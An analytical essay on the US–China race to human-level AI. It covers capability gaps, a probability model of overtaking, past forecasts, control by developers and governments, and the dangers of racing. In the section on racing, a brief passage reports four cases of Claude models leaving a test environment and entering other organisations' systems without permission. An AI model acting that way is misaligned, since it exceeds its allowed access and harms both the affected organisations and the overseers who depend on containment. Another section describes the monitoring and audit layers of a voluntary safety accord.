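### Models that only their developers have seen

All these gaps compare public models, but the first human-level AI will exist before its developer releases it. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, for example, but its employees had been able to use a version of it since 24 February, according to company documentation cited by scaling01. Mythos Preview would score about 161 on Epoch's index, scaling01 estimates. Kimi K3 came out almost five months after Anthropic's staff got Mythos Preview and still scored nearly four points below that estimate.

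People usually measure a gap by how long ago the leader was as good as the follower is now. They can also measure it by how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. The two measures are equal if both sides improve at the same steady rate, but scaling01 found that they differed. On the trend up to July 2026, Chinese models would reach Mythos Preview's level in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced it and a year after its staff first had it.

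The forward-looking gap is in principle better for predicting who will build human-level AI first, because it compares the dates on which two countries reach the same level. But it depends on a forecast, which here has a 90% range of about nine to 14 months. Chinese developers also have unreleased models. The American and Chinese delays cancel out only if they are equally long, and scaling01 thinks American safety tests take about a month longer.

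### Turning a gap into a probability

Suppose that the gap moves up and down at random, and that a typical change over one year is s months. Some of the changes cancel out over time, so after T years the typical total change is s√T rather than s × T. If the gap today is g months, China will be ahead after T years only if the total change in its favour is larger than g. Assuming that such changes follow a bell curve, the chance is:

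chance of overtaking = Φ(−g / (s√T))

Φ is the normal distribution function, which gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point.

If the gap is Epoch's average of seven months, the yearly swing is five months and human-level AI is three years away, the typical change in the gap over that time is 5 × √3, or about 8.7 months. To overtake, China would need a favourable change of more than 0.81 times that size, which has a 21% chance if changes follow a bell curve. The table shows the chance for other dates and for two other gaps, which are roughly the gap that Epoch's scores give for Kimi K3 and the forward-looking gap for Mythos Preview.

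| Gap today | Human-level AI in 1 year | In 3 years | In 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 21% | 32% | 36% |
| 7 months | 8% | 21% | 27% |
| 11 months | 1% | 10% | 16% |

These numbers are only illustrative, but they show that the date of human-level AI matters about as much as the gap. A seven-month lead is fairly safe if human-level AI is a year away and much less safe if it is five years away. If the three dates were equally likely, a follower seven months behind would have a 19% chance of overtaking the leader.

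If the gap shrank steadily by a month a year on top of the random changes, China's chance over three years would rise from 21% to 32%. If it grew at the same rate, the chance would fall to 12%.

The yearly swing of five months is a guess, but Epoch's figures provide a rough check. A gap that moved at random with a swing of five months a year would typically cover a range of about 14 months over three years. Over a period of about that length, the actual gap varied between four and 14 months, a range of ten. This suggests a swing of roughly 3.6 months, which would cut the three-year figure from 21% to 13%. One such period isn't enough to establish the true swing, though, and some of the measured movement only reflects when companies released their models.

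A follower is also more likely to lead at some point than to be leading when human-level AI is built. In this model, China has a 42% chance of taking the lead at least once in the next three years, exactly twice its chance of having the lead at the end. Even if a Chinese model reached the top of Epoch's index in 2027, an American company could still be first to human-level AI.

### What the formula leaves out

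The formula's weakest assumption is that moving from one month behind to one month ahead is no harder than moving from seven months behind to five. Copying and distillation help a follower catch up but not overtake, so the gap might often shrink to a few months and then stop shrinking. This is consistent with Epoch's measure, on which the gap has never fallen below four months. If the pattern is real, the true chance of overtaking is lower than the table's estimates.

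Automated AI research could also help the leader. At Anthropic, Claude led less than 1% of model development tasks in February 2026 and 26% in August, under human supervision, according to Huxiu. If better models speed up the development of even better ones, the company that starts ahead extends its lead every year, and the case in which the gap grows by a month a year may be an underestimate.

Other assumptions understate the follower's chance of overtaking. A bell curve makes very large changes extremely rare, but a seven-month lead could disappear if a war over Taiwan cut off the supply of American chips, or if the US government ordered its companies to stop. It could also disappear if a Chinese developer found a new method that needed far less compute and kept it secret.

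The formula also treats each country as a single developer. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts America's three leading companies with a changing group of dozens in China. CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* adds that the leading Chinese developers are now much closer to each other than China is to the United States. Many developers at about the same level give China more chances to get lucky.

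For instance, if two Chinese developers were both seven months behind and their luck was independent, the chance that at least one of them would be ahead in three years would be 38% rather than 21%. Their luck would not be independent, because they face the same export controls and the same American leader, so the true figure would be somewhere in between. Epoch also already measures the gap between the best model in each country, and the United States has several developers who could get lucky too.

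These corrections seem more likely to lower China's chance than to raise it, because the limits of copying always apply and automated research is already under way, while a war or a shutdown may never happen. If human-level AI arrives in about three years, a chance of 10% to 20% seems more reasonable than 21%. The estimate should be higher if it arrives much later.

### Forecasts of who will be first

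People have made such forecasts for a long time, usually without giving probabilities. In 2017 Axios asked four experts about the geopolitics of AI for *The war to create the singularity*, and three named the country they thought would make the breakthrough to superhuman intelligence. Ian Bremmer, who founded the consultancy Eurasia Group, chose the United States. Andrew Moore, then dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, and the entrepreneur Azeem Azhar chose China.

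Bremmer's reasons were that America had the best universities and the most innovative private sector, and that Beijing would struggle to combine ideas from many different fields. The argument isn't settled, because the question was about superhuman intelligence, which nobody has built yet. But Bremmer's answer looks the best of the three so far, because American companies have built every frontier model since 2023.

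Moore was most wrong about timing. He thought that nothing researchers were then working on would lead to superhuman AI, and put the chance of the necessary breakthrough at about 5% in any decade. Yet today's leading models still use the Transformer, which Google researchers introduced that same year.

*China-AI forecasts*, a 2024 post on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, went further than Bremmer. According to the post, China was "very unlikely" to mount a meaningful challenge in the race to transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the whole economy, without major political reforms first. Its argument was that few middle-income countries become rich, and that nearly all those that have done so without oil are democracies with a strong rule of law.

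That forecast now looks wrong, at least as a claim about whether China could compete. Within about two years, a Chinese model ranked third in the world on one major index. The mistake was to rely on China's average income when only a small part of the country builds AI. A commenter pointed this out at the time, noting that China's richer coastal provinces have about 480 million people and produce most of its advanced technology.

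Another commenter predicted that if an American company built human-level AI, China could pool its chips and have its own within about a year, even without stealing the American system. The gaps measured since then fit this prediction much better than they fit the post.

After DeepSeek's success, another LessWrong post, *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?*, collected forecasts of this kind and accused the forum of failing to admit its errors. Its examples included a remark by Connor Leahy, who runs an AI company in London, that there was "no appreciable risk from non-Western countries". Leahy replied that he had been describing the situation two years earlier, and that other countries had since joined the race.

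Several people defended the old forecasts by saying they were about China getting ahead, not following closely. That is true of some of the forecasts but not of the 2024 post, which expressed doubt that China could even compete. A better defense, from another reply, was that hardly anyone had heard of DeepSeek before its V3 model, so a correct forecast would have had to predict that an unknown Chinese company would soon do something impressive.

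The critic then made the opposite mistake by insisting that China had "obviously caught up", although the best Chinese model in mid-2025 was about five months behind on Epoch's index. People made the same mistake about Kimi K3 a year later. Forecasters have tended to underrate China before a strong Chinese model appears and overrate it in the weeks afterwards.

The best-known recent account of the race is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. In it, a fictional American company called OpenBrain starts about six months ahead of its Chinese rival, DeepCent. OpenBrain stays ahead throughout, even though Beijing gives nearly half of China's AI compute to a project led by DeepCent and Chinese spies steal one of OpenBrain's models.

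The scenario describes one possible course of events, so we can't infer from it how likely the authors thought a Chinese win was. Its starting gap of six months was close to what Epoch and CAISI measured in 2026. The authors have since revised mainly the timing, and by the end of 2025 they expected AI to take over programming a few years later than in the scenario. A delay like that helps China in the simple model above, where, with a seven-month gap, its chance rises from 8% after one year to 27% after five.

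Earlier predictions that another country would take the lead have not come true so far. Japan's Fifth Generation project failed. Ben Goertzel thought in 2009 that China could come to lead AGI research, but the United States still leads. This record is too short to support a percentage estimate of how likely a follower is to overtake the leader.

scaling01's extrapolations from July 2026 will be easier to check. On the Artificial Analysis index, Moonshot was due to pass Anthropic in February 2027 and Chinese models as a group were due to pass American ones late that year. On Epoch's index, they would never catch up. The events of the autumn favour the second forecast, since Moonshot's best model was 18 points behind Anthropic's in December. If a Chinese model scores 161 on Epoch's index before the end of 2026, China will be catching up faster than that forecast allowed. If none has done so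 by the middle of 2027, the gap will have grown to more than a year.

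## Who would control the first human-level AI

A country's companies could build the first human-level AI without its government deciding how the AI is used. Several parties would have some control over the system: the developer, its staff, the government with authority over the developer, the owners of the chips, and the government of the country where the chips are. Most of them could stop the system more easily than use it.

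### The developer, the chip owners and the host country

The developer starts in the strongest position because it has the trained model and the people who know how to run it. But the model is a fairly small file. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte each, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone who copied the file could run the model on their own chips, so the developer's control depends on keeping the file secret.

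Many developers don't own the chips they use. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google and Meta build their own models, so either could own both the first human-level AI and the chips it ran on. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their compute from companies on this list.

If a cloud company had a dispute with OpenAI, it could switch off the machines, but it would have no right to use the model stored on them. OpenAI could then move to another supplier with enough spare chips. Moving would be harder during training, which may need 100,000 chips in one place, than afterward, when a developer can run copies of the model at many sites. Epoch's data leaves out some chip owners, so the 71% is approximate.

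A host country that seized a data centre would have the chips, but the developer could erase the local copy of the model and run another copy elsewhere. The host also needs the home government's permission to import the next generation of chips. A host therefore has the most leverage when it holds a large share of a developer's compute that the developer can't quickly replace.

### The order of 12 June 2026

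The United States has used its legal authority against a leading developer. On 12 June 2026, the government ordered Anthropic to bar every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company believed that someone had shown officials a way around Fable's safeguards, and that the method revealed only capabilities that other public models also had.

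The Commerce Department relied on its power to tell a company privately that it needs an export licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that this use of the power was new because it treated a model as a controlled item and access over the internet as an export. The department's published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 had not treated such access as an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department authority over remote access, which suggests the department may not already have had it. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued.

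On 26 June a second letter allowed some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff to use Mythos 5. Four days later the department lifted the controls on both models after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

The government had taken a product away from hundreds of millions of people within hours, without a new law or a court hearing. But it did not take the model, and would have needed Anthropic's help to use it for its own purposes. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that some people suspected the government of singling Anthropic out, because the Department of War had designated the company a supply chain risk in February. If they were right, control of the first human-level AI could depend partly on how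 well its developer gets on with the president.

### Can the staff still refuse?

Programmers have sometimes forced their employers to change course. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse military drone footage, and Google let the contract lapse. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days.

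These threats worked because the companies could not easily replace the people making them. But in 2024, Google dismissed about 50 employees after protests over a cloud contract with Israel.

The formula for research output in the section on automated programming, 1/(0.5/K + 0.5/L), gives a rough idea of how automation would change this. Suppose a developer has one unit of compute (K) and one unit of human labour (L). If half the staff walk out, its research output falls by a third. Now suppose AI adds nine units of labour, ignoring the compute it would use. The same walkout would then reduce output by only about 0.5%.

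The few leading researchers who choose what to work on would keep much more bargaining power than ordinary programmers, who would lose most of theirs well before the researchers did. In the version of the formula that counts human judgement separately, losing half of that judgement would cut output by 32% even with the nine units of automated labour.

Staff can also influence a company by telling outsiders what it is doing, and automation doesn't change that as long as people can still see the work. But a company that needs fewer people can let fewer people see the work. A small group could then run a very powerful system with hardly anyone able to object.

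### Tomasik's prediction

Brian Tomasik, who writes about ethics and future technology, expected governments to take control of human-level AI. In *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2013), he argued that human-level AI would threaten national security, and that powerful militaries would not leave it in private hands indefinitely. He thought the US military would eventually confiscate the project from a company such as Google or Facebook, unless the military was already ahead in secret. He also thought the government could run such a project, citing the Manhattan Project, the space race and ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet.

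Tomasik thought governments would probably end up controlling AI development, or at least working closely with a company like Google. He allowed for three exceptions. AI might improve too suddenly for any government to react, developers might stay hidden, or they might move to a country where nobody could take them over.

Thirteen years later, no government has confiscated a leading American developer, and none of Tomasik's exceptions explains why, since the companies announce their models at press events and officials have had years to react. A better explanation is that private investors have supplied more money than governments. The Colossus 2 data centre alone cost about as much as the Manhattan Project, adjusted for inflation, although Tomasik had quoted Altman's prediction that governments would probably "out-resource any private company" once they got serious. The US government can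 also get much of what it wants by giving orders to privately funded companies.

The weaker version of Tomasik's prediction, that governments would work closely with the developers, has held up well. Confiscation is also no longer a fringe idea. Fortune (2026) quotes Alex Karp, head of the defence software company Palantir, warning other executives that "the momentum is on the side of people who want to nationalize" the leading AI companies. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) argue for public ownership on the basis of democratic values rather than national security. Tomasik's argument was about what would happen when human-level AI was close, so its strongest test may still be to come.

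The U.S. government could also own part of the AI companies. Altman has suggested that they each give 5% of their shares to a public fund, and OpenAI's 5% would be worth about $42.6 billion at its March 2026 valuation, according to Tom's Hardware. The government already owns about 10% of the chipmaker Intel, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*. A 5% stake would not let the government direct OpenAI, and it could make officials more lenient. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) notes that the government would have a financial interest in decisions about whether to limit the company's models.

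### The White House Accord

The US government has asked AI companies to police themselves. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's AI business signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor to check it too, and have independent board members oversee the results.

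The accord creates no legal duties. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Trump called it "morally binding", while Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start". Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, three of the five largest owners of AI chips, have not signed it.

In December the companies agreed to deadlines. By the 31st, each is to form its safety team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards and should aim to have a board committee meet to review them. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline to finish their work. A company could therefore keep every pledge on time and still build human-level AI before its first audit was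 complete.

### The National Security Agency

The government's less public influence may matter more. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary process in which officials can examine a powerful new model for up to 30 days before its developer gives it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The framework for these reviews was confidential, and Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president to make it public.

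The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, plays a large part in this. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reports that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them, which he does not name.

VandeHei also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they might with enough compute. The administration asked them to pause the work, partly because it feared China would steal it, and it is unclear whether all three did. The NSA has since disputed reports that it asked for a pause (Barrett 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

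If VandeHei is right, the government has tried to influence what AI companies research as well as what they sell. Influence over research matters most, since the first human-level AI will exist before it is released. But the NSA seems to have learned of the encryption research because the companies told it, so a company that kept quiet about a human-level AI might control it alone for some time.

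### China's controls

Beijing has more ways to direct its companies, and is adding to them. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. Companies would need permission to deploy restricted models abroad, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft exempts technology that is already public and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would stay freely exportable. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

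Unlike the American order of 12 June, the draft does not cover access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. A foreign customer could still use a restricted Chinese model over the internet, but the model's developer would need permission to install a copy on a server in Malaysia. The rule therefore seems aimed at keeping the model file within Beijing's reach. It could cause problems for Alibaba and ByteDance, which train their flagship models in South-East Asia.

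The Chinese state also holds small stakes in some companies. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. This suggests that the number of shares a government owns matters less than the rights attached to them. Companies also need approval from China's internet regulator before they offer chatbots to the public, and the national intelligence law requires organisations to support the intelligence services. Officials can stop important researchers from travelling, and have blocked the sale of an AI start-up to Meta.

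Companies also know what can happen if they defy the government. In 2020 regulators halted the financial company Ant Group's stock market listing two days before trading was due to start, shortly after its founder, Jack Ma, had criticised them in a speech. A Chinese developer with human-level AI would find it very hard to refuse an order from Beijing. But officials would still have to know what the developer had built and what it could do, and they would depend on its engineers to run it.

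### From first to dominant

The case for racing assumes that whoever gets human-level AI first can turn it into lasting power. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called the extreme version of this a decisive strategic advantage, a lead "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination", as quoted by Mateusz, a researcher at the think tank Convergence Analysis. The argument has five steps:

1. Human-level AI takes over AI research and soon produces superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything.
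2. Superintelligence makes research into weapons, hacking and other technologies much faster.
3. The leader's technology pulls far ahead before any rival has a similar system.
4. This lets the leader overcome its rivals' defences, including their nuclear weapons.
5. The leader acts before its rivals catch up, and stops them from ever doing so.

The speed-up in AI research already under way gives some support to the first two steps, but the argument is right only if all five steps are. Even if each step had an 80% chance of being right given the ones before it, the argument would have only about a one in three chance.

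The fourth step is probably the weakest. The political scientist James Fearon argues in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection published by RAND, that AI will not end the nuclear powers' ability to destroy one another. A first strike would have to work perfectly without a realistic test, while the defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random and disconnect its systems from outside networks. If a country had 600 warheads, roughly what China had in 2025, and an attack destroyed 99% of them, the remaining six could destroy several cities.

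Fearon worries more about AI helping small groups make biological or chemical weapons, or turn societies against themselves. Being first would give a country little protection against these threats if the technology later spread.

Mateusz doubts that even a very large advantage would let one country control another. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan and still failed to get the governments it wanted. This comparison is a little unfair, because the leading country might not need to govern China. It might only need to disable China's largest data centres whenever they came close to producing a rival system. That would be much easier than an occupation, but China could still respond with nuclear weapons.

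CNAS makes a more practical objection, that a country gains wealth or influence from human-level AI only once it can use it for valuable tasks at a reasonable cost. This applies to lesser forms of power too. Its report lists economic growth, influence over information and new military capabilities as ways AI could shift power between the two countries. It also lists loss of control and political upheaval, which could both leave the winner worse off. CNAS advises Washington to prepare to reverse-engineer or steal human-level AI if China builds it first. If that is realistic, China could do the same to the United States, and neither country can count on keeping its lead.

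### Why racing could defeat its own purpose

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts for the sake of argument that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and argues that this makes a race extremely dangerous. If China believed an American project was about to make Chinese nuclear weapons useless, it would have good reason to attack the project's data centres first, perhaps with a limited strike or a cyberattack. The United States would have the same reason to attack a Chinese project.

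A decisive advantage would also require AI to improve extremely fast, which is when developers would be most likely to lose control of it. Companies already have trouble controlling weaker models. Mascellino reports four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission after reaching the internet from a test environment. If developers did keep control, whoever ran the system would have enormous power at home as well as abroad, so an American victory could destroy American democracy, which the race was meant to protect.

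Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back if it could be confident that the other would too. Some invented payoffs for one country show how this works:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

If p is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 3p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or p + 1. Holding back is better when p is above 50%. Inspections could therefore change a country's choice just by making it more confident that its rival will hold back. But if winning alone were worth more than 3, racing would always be better and inspections would not help. Many people who favour racing presumably believe winning alone is worth that much.

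Inspections would be difficult, though. In the RAND collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that military and civilian AI are often the same, so inspectors would have to see a country's most valuable commercial and military secrets. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from ordinary AI, but this seems less plausible because companies now train their most capable models for sale to the public. Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading countries and companies agree on ways to mark military systems, such as special hardware, and shut out anyone who refuses. That would help with weapons, but it would not reveal whether a company was secretly training a superintelligence.

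### A lead of weeks and a lead of two years

How much power the first country gains depends heavily on how long it stays ahead. Suppose human-level AI speeds up research by some factor, and the follower gets the same speed-up when it builds its own. The leader's advantage, measured in years of research at the old pace, is then that factor multiplied by the length of its lead.

| Speed-up of research | Lead of 3 weeks | Lead of 7 months | Lead of 2 years |
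|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 6 weeks | 14 months | 4 years |
| 10 times | 7 months | 6 years | 20 years |
| 50 times | 3 years | 29 years | 100 years |

The middle column uses the average gap between American and Chinese models since 2023. A three-week lead would bring little lasting power unless the speed-up was enormous, but a two-year lead could give a country technology that its rivals would otherwise have needed decades to develop.

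But research has to be turned into weapons before an army can use it. Suppose a new weapon used to take five years to design and three to test and build. If AI made the design work ten times as fast, the total would fall from eight years to three and a half, so even a country with a two-year lead would not have the weapon before its rival had human-level AI too. If AI also halved the time for testing and building, the weapon would be ready after two years, just as the rival caught up. Software avoids the manufacturing delay because a company can copy it immediately. Within three weeks, the leading country could find and use weaknesses in a rival's computer systems, perhaps including those of its AI developers, and extend a short lead.

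A long lead also gives the follower more time and more reason to steal the model or attack. Katzke and Futerman accept that a country that thinks it can still win has less reason to start a war. A lead of a few weeks is therefore fairly safe for everyone but may be worth little, while a two-year lead would be worth much more but would be more dangerous to hold. Rivals' beliefs about the gap may matter as much as its true size. Karl Mueller argues in the RAND collection that a government could attack because it wrongly thought its rival was about to gain a decisive advantage.

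The United States has held a long lead in a powerful technology before. It had the only atomic bombs from July 1945 to August 1949 but did not use them to stop the Soviet Union from building its own, partly because it had only about nine bombs at the end of 1946 and partly because few Americans wanted a new war. A country with human-level AI could probably copy it faster than the United States built bombs, but it might be just as reluctant to start a war.

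### What other countries can do

Countries that will not be first could build a system together. According to Epoch AI's customs-based count, about 18% of the AI compute installed since 2022 has gone to countries other than the United States and China. The same share of the world total at the end of 2025 would be about three million H100-equivalents, more than OpenAI was using then. These countries could in theory support a frontier developer, but American companies own or rent many of the chips, and the rest are spread over dozens of countries that would each want a say in the project.

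Airbus may be a better model for such a project than CERN, the European physics laboratory. CERN is a popular choice, but its yearly budget is well under a twentieth of what Colossus 2 cost. European governments backed Airbus from 1970 to compete with American aircraft makers, and it first delivered more airliners than Boeing in 2003. A joint AI project that took 33 years to catch up would probably not be first, though it could still make its members less dependent on others.

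Access agreements would be quicker. A country could pay for guaranteed use of an American or Chinese system, but a contract with the developer is not enough, since the June order cut off customers in allied countries as abruptly as everyone else. A safer agreement would be between governments, with a promise of notice before any cut-off and a copy of the model on servers in the customer's own country, though the developer's government might well refuse to let the model leave. Britain can also offer testing expertise, since its AI Security Institute helped Anthropic test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. Countries with such expertise can learn about new models early, even if they have no right to use them.

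Open-weight models offer more independence, because nobody can take back a file a country has already downloaded. The best ones trail the leading closed models by only a few months, and running one takes far fewer chips than training one. At one byte per parameter, a copy of Kimi K3 would fit in the memory of about 35 H100s. India's subsidised pool of 38,000 chips could therefore hold about 1,000 copies if every chip had as much memory as an H100. But developers may stop publishing their best models as they approach human-level AI. A country that relied on downloads would then still have a useful system, but it would fall further behind the leading models each month.

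A few countries could bargain with their place in the chip supply chain. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, South Korean companies make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, and Japan supplies essential chemicals. Threatening to withhold these supplies could help such countries win guaranteed access to human-level AI.

The threat is stronger than it looks because the stock of AI chips grows fast. At 3.3-fold growth a year, about 70% of the chips in use at the end of a year are less than a year old. If memory makers stopped supplying a country for a year, it would end the year with less than a third of the compute it had expected. Withholding ASML's machines would take longer to work, since chip factories could keep using the machines they already had.

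Such threats are also risky to carry out. In 2019 Japan restricted exports of three chip-making materials to South Korea during a political dispute. South Korean companies found other suppliers and began making more of the materials themselves, with little loss of production. The United States could also retaliate, because ASML's machines contain American parts, and Japan and South Korea rely on American troops for their defence. These countries would have a better chance if they negotiated together and did so before human-level AI arrived. Once a developer has the system and enough chips to run it, cutting off new supplies would slow its growth but could not take the system away.
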